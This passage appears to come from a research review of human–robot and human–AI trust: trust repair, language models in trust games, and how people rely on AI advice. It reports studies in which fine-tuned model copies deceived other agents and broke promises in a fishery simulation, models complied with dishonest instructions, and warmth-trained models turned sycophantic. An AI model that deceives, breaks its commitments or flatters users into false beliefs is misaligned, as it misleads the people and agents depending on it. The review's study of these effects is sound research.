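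An experiment by Bai and Chen seems to contradict this. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that they compared explanations in a navigation task and found that blaming external factors repaired trust best, while blaming a lack of integrity repaired it least. These results may be compatible. Blaming an outside cause can work if people believe it, because it gives them a reason to think the robot itself still works. Calling a question ambiguous sounds more like an excuse, and may annoy the person who asked it. Admitting a lack of skill is also very different from admitting dishonesty, because a robot can improve its skill, whereas admitting dishonesty casts doubt on everything else it says.

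Whether people see a failure as one of competence or integrity also affects how well an apology works. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. The robot then either apologised or denied responsibility, and the experimenters framed the failure as a lack of competence or a lack of integrity. An apology could help repair trust when people blamed the failure on a lack of competence.

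Promises are risky because the robot may fail again. In an online study, *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot repeatedly said one thing while its body language suggested another. It lost more trust when it promised to do better and then broke the promise than when it only apologised. The learning rule explains part of this. If a promise raises someone's expectation from 0.5 to 0.7, the next failure produces a larger prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.3, her expectation falls by 0.21 instead of 0.15. But it ends at 0.49, which is still higher than the 0.35 it would have reached without a promise. She would end up trusting the robot less than that only if she also took the broken promise as evidence that the robot's word is worthless, which is a loss of moral trust.

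*WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises also lose their power to restore a robot's perceived ability and integrity as failures accumulate. When Esterwood and Robert tested four repair strategies over several failures, none brought trust back to its original level. *When Robots Say No* points out that trust may not have had time to recover between failures. People would also have reason to discount later apologies. The first may persuade them that a mistake was unusual, but after a third mistake, the robot's record is better evidence of its reliability than another apology.

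Human-likeness might make trust repair more effective, since an apology makes little sense from something that cannot regret anything. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* considers whether the mixed results could be explained by how differently people perceive a robot's mind. For instance, an apology may mean more to someone who thinks the robot has feelings. The promise that worked only on people who found the robot very human-like gives this idea some support, although the robot made it before any failure.

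De Visser and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's manner can matter more than its appearance. When they added human-like repair behaviour, most of the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human disappeared. So a designer who wants people to forgive a machine's errors may not need to give it a face. The drawback, as with any other kind of resilience, is that a company can quickly add an apology to a chatbot and keep people's trust without fixing the fault.

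An explanation can win forgiveness for an error, but it is more useful if it also tells people when the agent is likely to fail again. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* warns that explanations can increase misplaced confidence, and suggests that those given after an error should make clear what the system cannot do. If the chatbot tells the tenant that it doesn't know about this year's changes to the law, she can look those up herself and still let it draft her letter.

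## How language models behave when they are trusted

In most of the games so far, the machine followed a fixed rule. A language model can choose how much to return, so researchers can study the trustee's behavior as well as the trustor's. Results vary widely. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, ChatGPT returned little to people who trusted it, while in Jiang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o bots returned far more than the people they competed with.

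### How a model plays the game

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for much of the later work. The researchers wrote the rules of the trust game as a short prompt that ended with the question of how much of its $10 the model would give to an anonymous player. In repeated games, a second copy of the model played the trustee and responded with the amount it would return.

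Researchers question a model many times because a single answer is weak evidence of how it behaves. They can vary the answers by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word, or by asking the model to play different people. Xie and colleagues did both. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, such as a 28-year-old software engineer in New York whose parents are teachers, and counted each as a participant. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) uses a temperature close to zero, so nearly all the variation comes from the personas.

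Fifty-three personas all reflect one model's idea of how a chef or a police officer behaves, so they are not equivalent to 53 people. A researcher can also generate a thousand more for very little money. A small p-value may therefore show that a result is stable for that model and prompt, but not that it would hold for other models or prompts.

GPT-4's personas sent an average of $6.90, compared with $6.00 for people in Cox's experiment. When the trustee could return nothing, the personas sent $6.30 and people sent $3.60. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. But Cox measures trust as the difference between the two amounts, which is $2.40 for people and only $0.60 for GPT-4. The rest of what they sent looks like generosity, which is easier when the money is imaginary, as it was for GPT-4.

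Generosity could also explain another of their results. Given a 46 per cent chance of success, 72 per cent of GPT-4's personas took a risk on another player, but only 21 per cent took the same risk on a gamble. The figures for people were 54 and 29 per cent. Taking the risk on a player also gave that player money, while the gamble benefited nobody else.

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues tested the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in a trust game between November 2023 and January 2024 (*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, 2025). In a single round, the chatbots sent about as much as people did, but they differed more from people in what they returned as trustees and in how they played over several rounds. Telling a chatbot to be selfish or unselfish changed its decisions more than switching to another company's chatbot did. The chatbots' reactions to the other player's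 moves seemed mostly random.

These chatbots are now several generations old, but the studies are still useful for their methods and as a warning that a model's "level of trust" may largely depend on the character it has been told to play.

### Feeding each answer into the next prompt

Yan, Zhu and Zhu's 2026 study tries to get beneath a single answer to what a model expects of trustees in general. It uses a chain of prompts:

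1. The researchers choose a starting return rate, such as 0.9, which means that trustees return 90 per cent of what they receive.
2. A program invents five earlier games. The trustors send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, which the rules triple, and each dollar the trustees receive has a 90 per cent chance of going back.
3. A prompt shows the model these five results and asks it, as a behavioural economist, to predict what fraction the next trustee will return.
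4. The model's answer replaces the 0.9, and the program uses it to invent five new games for the next prompt.

Yan and colleagues repeated this for 30 rounds. They ran 270 chains for each model, starting from nine different return rates.

The chain works because each answer is a compromise between the five games and the model's prior expectation. If the model expects trustees to return less than 90 per cent, it will answer slightly below 90 per cent. The next five games will then look less generous, so the next answer will tend to be lower still. Because the model has no access to earlier rounds, the influence of the starting rate fades, while the model's own expectation affects every answer.

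Suppose a model expects a return rate of 0.372, the human average, and gives this expectation as much weight as 17 observed dollars. (That weight roughly matches the spread of results in human experiments.) The five games show it what happened to 75 dollars, so on average

new answer = (17 × 0.372 + 75 × previous answer) / 92.

| Round | Chain that starts at 0.90 | Chain that starts at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
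| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The chain's starting point hardly affects the answers by round 20. Yan and colleagues' real chains also typically settled within 20 rounds. Individual answers keep varying around the average, and the researchers treat the distribution of these answers as the model's expectations.

Of the 20 models tested between November 2025 and January 2026, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution of return rates. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if each trustee were one of two types. Models that users preferred in blind comparisons were not reliably closer to the human distribution.

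GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on who was sending the money. It predicted that trustees would return about 18 per cent to a cold and incompetent sender, 20 per cent to a cold but competent one, 35 per cent to a warm but incompetent one, and 45 per cent to a warm and competent one. Warmth mattered far more than competence, as it did when Samson and Zaleskiewicz described trustees to people.

Yan and colleagues call these expectations "trustworthiness priors", but they asked the model what somebody else would do. A model may predict accurately how honest others are without being honest itself. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4.1 play the trustee after seeing one earlier game, and tested how well its expectations predicted what it returned. The correlation was 0.82. It was the same when they used the human distribution instead, and 0.79 when they assumed that every return rate was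 equally likely, so most of the predictive power came from the game GPT-4.1 had just seen. The method seems to measure what a model expects of others well, but there is little evidence so far that it measures how the model itself will behave.

### Differences between recent models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. Scores on an index of trusting behaviour from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

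That index describes models as trustors. The last round of a repeated cooperation game reveals more about how they might behave as trustees, because the partner can no longer reward or punish them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, whereas people usually do so 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

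Cooperation also changed unpredictably between model generations. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. These figures are a poor guide to how the companies' newer models behave.

Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 48 times as often as GPT-5 Nano (71.5 compared with 1.5 per cent). The exact ratio means little, because the two models faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano played against other language models as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, and only once against each in each game. Claude's average depended heavily on its opponents, since it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent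 after a partner had defected. The models still differed in how they responded to cooperation, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 per cent of the time after a partner had done so.

### Training a model to distrust its users

Affonso attributes these differences mainly to how each company trains its models, but could not test this. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) directly tested one possible influence, what a model has read about the people who use AI. They generated sets of articles, reports and forum threads about the same 1,625 uses of AI assistants, changing only the users' motives. For example, researchers in one set used AI literature reviews to make findings accessible to the public, while those in another used them to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders.

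Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of the model Qwen3-32B on each set. They call the copies trained on text about helpful users *prosocial* and those trained on text about exploitative users *antisocial*. Each copy then played the trustor, starting with $10.

With no information about a partner's past behaviour, the prosocial copies predicted they would get more money back than the antisocial ones did, whether the partner was a person, a regular user of AI assistants or an AI agent. The difference was largest for AI-assistant users. The prosocial copies also sent more money to people and AI-assistant users, with a smaller difference for AI agents. Both kinds of copy sent more than the original model.

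The researchers then showed the copies a record of ten past exchanges in which the partner had returned a lot (*reciprocal*) or very little (*exploitative*). In some versions, a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

| Partner and record | Prosocial copies sent | Antisocial copies sent |
|---|---|---|
| Person, reciprocal | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user, reciprocal | $8.60 | $3.70 |
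| Random device, reciprocal | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

A good record raised transfers from both kinds of copy but did not remove the difference between them. The antisocial copies still sent $1.30 less to people and $4.90 less to AI-assistant users than the prosocial copies did. Yet both kinds of copy predicted that an AI-assistant user with this record would return about $15 if sent the full $10. A person who turned down such a profit might be averse to betrayal, or might not want the partner to gain. With a model, the mismatch may only mean that the transfer and the prediction, which were prompted separately, drew on different parts of what the model had learned.

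Neither kind of training produced well-calibrated trust. The antisocial copies sent over $7 to a device that had returned very little, so they were not simply cautious. The prosocial copies sent nothing to a person after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Its prosocial copies also sent strangers more than its antisocial copies did ($3.40 compared with $1.10), although they expected slightly less back. Unlike with Qwen, the prosocial copies also sent more with the exploitative device. The training therefore had the same broad effect in both models, but some finer patterns may be specific to Qwen.

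When antisocial documents made up only 1 per cent of the training text, the model endorsed their view of users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that published reports about how people use AI could shape how future models treat people. This risk is plausible, although such reports probably make up far less than 1 per cent of a commercial model's training text.

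### Trust between models

People increasingly use teams of AI agents, in which one model may rely on another. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to build trust between two copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. In some versions, the copies made friendly small talk or the researchers inserted a pre-written friendly conversation. In others, the researchers told the trusting copy that it already had a good relationship with its partner.

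They then measured trust in three ways. The trustor answered an 18-item questionnaire designed for close human relationships, responded to 36 investment prompts, and was given an argument against one of its answers. The argument was always the same for a given question and model, so any extra persuasion came from the relationship.

Building trust made all three models easier to persuade, but its effect on investment was much less consistent. Gemini generally invested more, GPT-4o and DeepSeek changed little, and DeepSeek often invested less when the budgets were large. Across two dozen ways of building trust, those that most improved one kind of measure often had little effect on another or made it worse.

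Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models whether they trust each other can be misleading, and suspect that the friendly questionnaire answers were partly flattery. Persuasion may also be an imperfect measure of trust, since an agreeable model might give way to anyone after a pleasant chat. Whether the cause is trust or agreeableness, if the tenant's chatbot negotiates with her landlord's, three rounds of small talk could weaken its position, and a low-stakes investment game might not reveal this.

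### What a back-transfer from a model shows

A model gives up nothing by returning imaginary money. Buyl and colleagues offered models budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Before any trust-building, Gemini's average investment fell from 58 per cent of the smallest budget to 33 per cent of the largest. GPT-4o's fell from 79 to 71 per cent, and DeepSeek's was 75 per cent for both. Gemini may have imitated people's caution about large sums, although it had no more to lose with a larger budget.

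Models' training data probably also includes descriptions of the trust game, and Xie and colleagues' prompt follows the original closely, so a model that returns a third of the money might be repeating published findings about how people play. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with arbitrary letters, which removed one clue but left the familiar payoffs. Researchers could test for recall by disguising the game as an ordinary task with unusual numbers and checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

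The wording of a prompt can affect a model's choice even when the payoffs do not change. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives an example of two prompts with the same payoffs. One offers a choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, so its wording indicates which choice is wrong.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that telling a model it was playing with a copy of itself could change how much it contributed to a common fund, but the effect was fragile. Pairs of models contributed up to 10 points per round. When both were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less if told that its partner was also GPT-4o than if told only that the partner was an AI. After the researchers reworded the prompts, the difference was 0.5 points. Llama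 4 went from contributing 1.1 points less to contributing about 0.4 points more. However, the researchers also stopped repeating the rules each round and stopped asking the models for reasons, so the new wording may not explain the whole change.

Rewording a game does not always change how a model plays it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a similar game as a community project, and a cooperative Llama model remained cooperative while OpenAI's o1-mini still tended to defect. This was a single run, but it suggests that some differences between models persist when the wording changes. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tests each model with many neutral versions of the same prompt. A result that holds across all of them is more likely to reflect the model than the wording.

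Researchers often use a model's stated reasons to explain its choices. Xie and colleagues asked each persona to state its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount to give. One expressed a strong belief in human goodness and gave all $10, while a more cautious analyst gave $5. Xie and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the amounts were not random, but the persona could have produced both the stated reasons and the amount without the reasons causing the choice. Long and Teplica cite research in which models' explanations often did not match how they reached their decisions.

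### From games to ordinary work

Stated reasons are more useful when researchers can check them against later actions. Kumar and colleagues did this by simulating five agents that shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubled each month, up to 100 tons, so each agent could catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. The agents discussed their catches publicly and kept private plans.

Five copies of the original model always sustained the lake's fish stock for the full 12 months. When one antisocial copy replaced one of them, all 15 groups failed, after 3.7 months on average. With a prosocial copy instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted the full year. The antisocial copy planned in private to mislead the others in every run, and it broke 82 per cent of its promises to limit its catch the following month. In one run it chose 12 tons because it reasoned that so small an excess could be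 "easily explained away", and later told the others that it had not meant to cause trouble. The private plan, the public promise and the catch together are strong evidence that the agent was untrustworthy.

The same training affected how the model dealt with everyday requests. The antisocial copies attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. Yet they gave considerably more help than the original model with malicious requests, and slightly less with harmless ones.

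The antisocial copies, which sent people less money than the prosocial ones did, were also deceptive in the fishery and less responsible with requests. This is some of the best evidence that behavior in games can be related to behavior elsewhere. But Kumar and colleagues deliberately made the two kinds of copies extremely different, and tested them as trustors, not trustees. Their results do not show that, among ordinary commercial models, those that return more money are more honest with their users.

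Generosity in a trust game may not make a language model trustworthy at work, where it usually handles somebody else's money. If a chatbot that returns half of everything in the game were negotiating for a tenant, its generosity would be at her expense. A model might also serve its user faithfully and still deserve no trust from the other side, because it may follow dishonest instructions. Affonso cites experiments in which language models complied with such instructions 79 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for human agents.

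A test of whether a tenant can trust a chatbot should resemble the work she gives it. Researchers could remove a page from her tenancy agreement and see whether the chatbot tells her that a page is missing, or pay the chatbot's maker for referrals to a law firm and see whether its advice changes. Unlike the trust game, these tests have a correct answer about what the chatbot should do for her.

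## Whether people rely on advice when it is right

Researchers can also judge how well people use a chatbot's advice by asking questions with known answers, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and having the chatbot give advice that is sometimes wrong. They can then compare how often people follow the advice with how often they should. They can't make this comparison when the question is a moral dilemma.

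*Acceptance of right advice* is the share of an agent's correct recommendations that people follow, and *acceptance of wrong advice* is the share of its incorrect ones that they follow. The *gap*, which is the first share minus the second, measures how well people tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows 90 per cent of the right advice and 90 per cent of the wrong advice has a gap of zero, however much she trusts the agent.

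### Why more trust can mean worse answers

Suppose a chatbot is right about 80 per cent of questions. Users who reject its advice work out the answer for themselves and are right 60 per cent of the time. (They sometimes end up with the chatbot's answer anyway, so rejecting right advice is not always a mistake.) Three groups of users would do as follows:

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap | All advice accepted | Correct answers |
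|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 20 points | 86.0% | 80.4% |
| 97% | 95% | 2 points | 96.6% | 79.6% |
| 90% | 30% | 60 points | 78.0% | 85.2% |

Out of 100 questions, the first group receives right advice on 80 and accepts it on 72. It also accepts the wrong advice on 14 of the other 20. These users answer the remaining 14 questions themselves and get 8.4 right on average, for a total of 80.4 correct answers.

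If *a* is the share of right advice that users accept and *b* the share of wrong advice, then

share correct = 0.60 + 0.32*a* − 0.12*b*.

Accepting right advice raises the chance of being correct from 60 per cent to 100 per cent, while accepting wrong advice lowers it to zero. The coefficient for right advice is larger because the chatbot gives right advice four times as often as wrong advice.

The second group trusts the chatbot more than the first but does slightly worse. It accepts right advice 7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 25 points more often. The third group accepts the least advice and does best.

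Extra trust can still help. If acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice rose by the same number of percentage points, these users would get more answers right, because the chatbot is more accurate than they are. On questions with only two possible answers, anyone who rejects right advice must be wrong, and the three groups would score 78.0, 78.6 and 86.0 per cent. The second group would then narrowly beat the first, but the group with the largest gap would still be well ahead.

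### Counting changes of mind

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), one common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with an AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. Under this definition, a person who agrees with correct advice counts as relying on it appropriately, even if they would have reached the same answer without it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid the problem by asking people to answer each question twice, before and after they see the advice. They leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two shares from the rest:

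- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose the tenant and her chatbot disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot is right on 12, and she switches to its answer on 9 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75 per cent. She is right on the other 8 but keeps her answer on only 2, so her relative self-reliance is 25 per cent. She switches three quarters of the time whether the chatbot is right or wrong. For yes-or-no questions on which the two disagree, the gap is the sum of the two measures minus 100 points, which here is zero.

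Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their software could classify reviews with 86 per cent accuracy, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on half of them. Half of the participants saw only the software's verdict. The others also saw an explanation, which highlighted in colour the words that had most influenced the verdict.

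| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Reported trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlights raised relative AI reliance, although the result was at the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05). The small fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. Reported trust was almost the same in both groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

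Schemmer and colleagues report that the verdict-only group switched in 29.6 per cent of cases when the advice was right and in 28.1 per cent when it was wrong. They conclude from the group's high self-reliance that these people could recognise wrong advice, but the gap of only 1.5 points suggests otherwise. People in this group seem to have been reluctant to change their minds about anything. With the highlights, the gap was larger but still small, at about 8 points.

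Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if a person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Even the group with highlights did not meet this standard; its accuracy was not significantly higher after advice than before. The test was demanding because the advice was right only half the time on a two-way choice, so it was no better than a coin toss unless people could tell when it was right.

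Other kinds of explanation can raise one measure while lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only pointed out relevant features. But people who saw examples were less likely to stand by their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain. For example, the estimated fall in self-reliance ranged from 1 to about 25 per cent.

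### Trusting too often or at the wrong times

Following advice that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable. If an agent is right 99 per cent of the time, its user is right half the time, and she cannot tell when the agent is wrong, she should follow its advice every time. She will then accept all its wrong advice, but no other policy would make her right more often.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define a person's *reliance level* as how often she follows the AI when it disagrees with her own first answer. She over-relies if her level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower.

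Suppose the tenant and the chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot is right on 60. It quotes a current law in 50 of its answers, 45 of which are right, and quotes no law in the other 50, 15 of which are right. The tenant follows 40 of the answers that quote a law and 30 of those that don't.

| Strategy | Times she follows the chatbot | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
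| Always follow the chatbot | 100 | 60 |
| Follow it only when it quotes a law | 50 | 80 |
| Follow it 70 times, choosing as well as possible | 70 | 72 |
| What the tenant does | 70 | 60 |

She gets 20 fewer answers right than the ideal decision-maker. Following the chatbot 70 times instead of 50 would lose her 8 correct answers even if she chose the best 70 questions to follow it on, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. She loses another 12 by following it on the wrong questions, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the most she could gain from combining her judgement with the chatbot's. Here that is 20 answers, the difference between always following the chatbot and deciding ideally, so her reliance loss is 0.4 and her discrimination loss is 0.6.

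This division matters because the losses need different remedies. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes might persuade the tenant to follow this one less often, but she would not learn from it to look for a quoted law.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments, including one in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved their results, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their results very little, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

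In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also considering the participants' answers. People who learned the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words, but a similar reliance loss. It is unclear how a single accuracy figure helped them decide which of the AI's verdicts to follow.

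The ideal is also hard to estimate. Nearly every question in these experiments is different, so Guo and colleagues had to calculate the ideal choices from the same data they were analysing. This overstates how well the ideal decision-maker would do, and therefore overstates people's losses. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which tends to underestimate the ideal, and reached the same conclusions.

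### Reported trust and the use of advice

People who say they rely more on an AI tend to follow its advice more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between stated reliance and agreement with the AI's advice was 0.43, so stated reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. Stated reliance was higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

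Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 100 people to work on identifying emotions from photographs of faces. Each had a partner that was supposedly an AI, a robot or a person. For each photograph, the partner announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant decided whether to answer or let the partner answer.

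Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that a human partner raised trust but not reliance, though their averages make this doubtful. Participants gave the person a trust rating of 3.66 out of 7, slightly below the AI's 3.72. The person's rating was higher only when the analysis combined the AI with the robot, which scored 3.30. The robot had the lowest trust ratings but answered the most questions, 28 per cent compared with 22 for the person and 19 for the AI. With about 30 people in each group, this pattern could be due to chance.

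Waiting had a much clearer effect. The longer the partner took, the less people trusted it and the less often they let it answer. Participants never saw the partner's answers, so they had no evidence that slower answers were worse. They may have taken a long wait as a sign of difficulty, or just disliked waiting.

An earlier study, *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada, 2022), compared the same three kinds of partner on arithmetic and on recognising emotions. Before the partner made any mistakes, people trusted the AI more than the person, with the robot in between. The researchers suggest that a human-like body might moderate both excessive and insufficient trust in machines. However, they report a significant difference only between the AI and the person, so the robot may not have differed from either. Their suggestion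 also rests on trust ratings alone, and people can lower a rating without becoming better at spotting errors.

### Chatty and lengthy answers

In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people found false health information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the 477 participants tried what they thought was a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

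This seems to conflict with the investment adviser study, in which a chatty style had no significant effect on trust. The results may differ because small talk can seem unprofessional in finance, whereas Sundar suggests that a conversational answer about health seems tailored to the user's question. McVerry does not report the size of the effect, so it may also have been small.

Because every participant received false information, the experiment shows only that style affects how people judge wrong advice. A chatty style might also make correct advice seem more credible. If so, it would raise acceptance of both without helping people tell them apart, and whether users gained or lost would depend on how often the chatbot was right. Participants also rated credibility without having to act on the advice, so someone who rated the claim about ginger as credible might still go to her chemotherapy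 appointment.

People find longer answers more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Some questions were multiple choice, on academic subjects such as physics, and others were trivia. Participants saw the model's answer and usually an explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned to that answer.

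Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50 and perfect judgement 1. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the models' confidence about which answers were right did not reach them.

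People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of these questions overall. A participant who expected a model to do as well as it usually does would therefore have overestimated its accuracy in the study.

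A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at recognising which answers were right. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word responses.

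### Deferring to a robot that guesses

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow advice that contained no information. Before a simulated drone mission, the researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

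In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a human-like robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. The second took place online, with 423 people and three kinds of virtual robot.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when it agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
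| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but most still deferred to it. They were somewhat less likely to do so when their original answer was right. People who changed their answer had been less confident in it than those who kept it (about 49 compared with 66 out of 100 in the first experiment).

Whether this was unreasonable depends on what participants believed about the robot. If both kinds of target are equally likely, a person who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer only to a robot that is right more often. Participants never learned whether any answer was correct, so they could not tell whether the robot was more accurate than they were. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Deferring made sense given that belief, but they were mistaken to assume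 that an unfamiliar machine was good at its job.

Human-like features made little difference. In the first experiment, it did not matter whether the robot was physically present. In the second, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1 per cent with a machine that gave its verdicts only in a text box. The effect of human-likeness was statistically significant but only about three percentage points, and it seems to have come from speech, since the humanoid body added nothing.

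In both experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people deferred because they thought the robot competent, and not just to conform. This is plausible, but participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, so some may have decided it was intelligent to justify having followed it.

The results show that people can rely heavily on a machine without evidence that it is reliable, even when they take the decision seriously. They do not show how often trained soldiers would defer to a military system, because the participants were students and members of the public, and the memory task was nothing like real target identification.

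### Warmth training and errors

Style can affect how people judge advice, and training a language model to be warm can also make the advice itself worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, with the content meant to stay the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

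The warm models were wrong more often on all four kinds of question. The difference grew when users expressed sadness or stated a false belief:

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

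When a user who felt down said he thought the Earth was flat, a warm model sympathised and agreed with him, while the original model corrected him. Ibrahim and colleagues report in their summary that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase for plain questions was below that range.

Something about the warm style probably caused the extra errors, not just a general loss of ability. After warmth training, most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on one of these. Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. However,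 the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

A developer can also make a chatbot warmer without retraining it, by instructing it to be warm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that such instructions also increased errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than those from retraining. For two models, the increase reached 12 and 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

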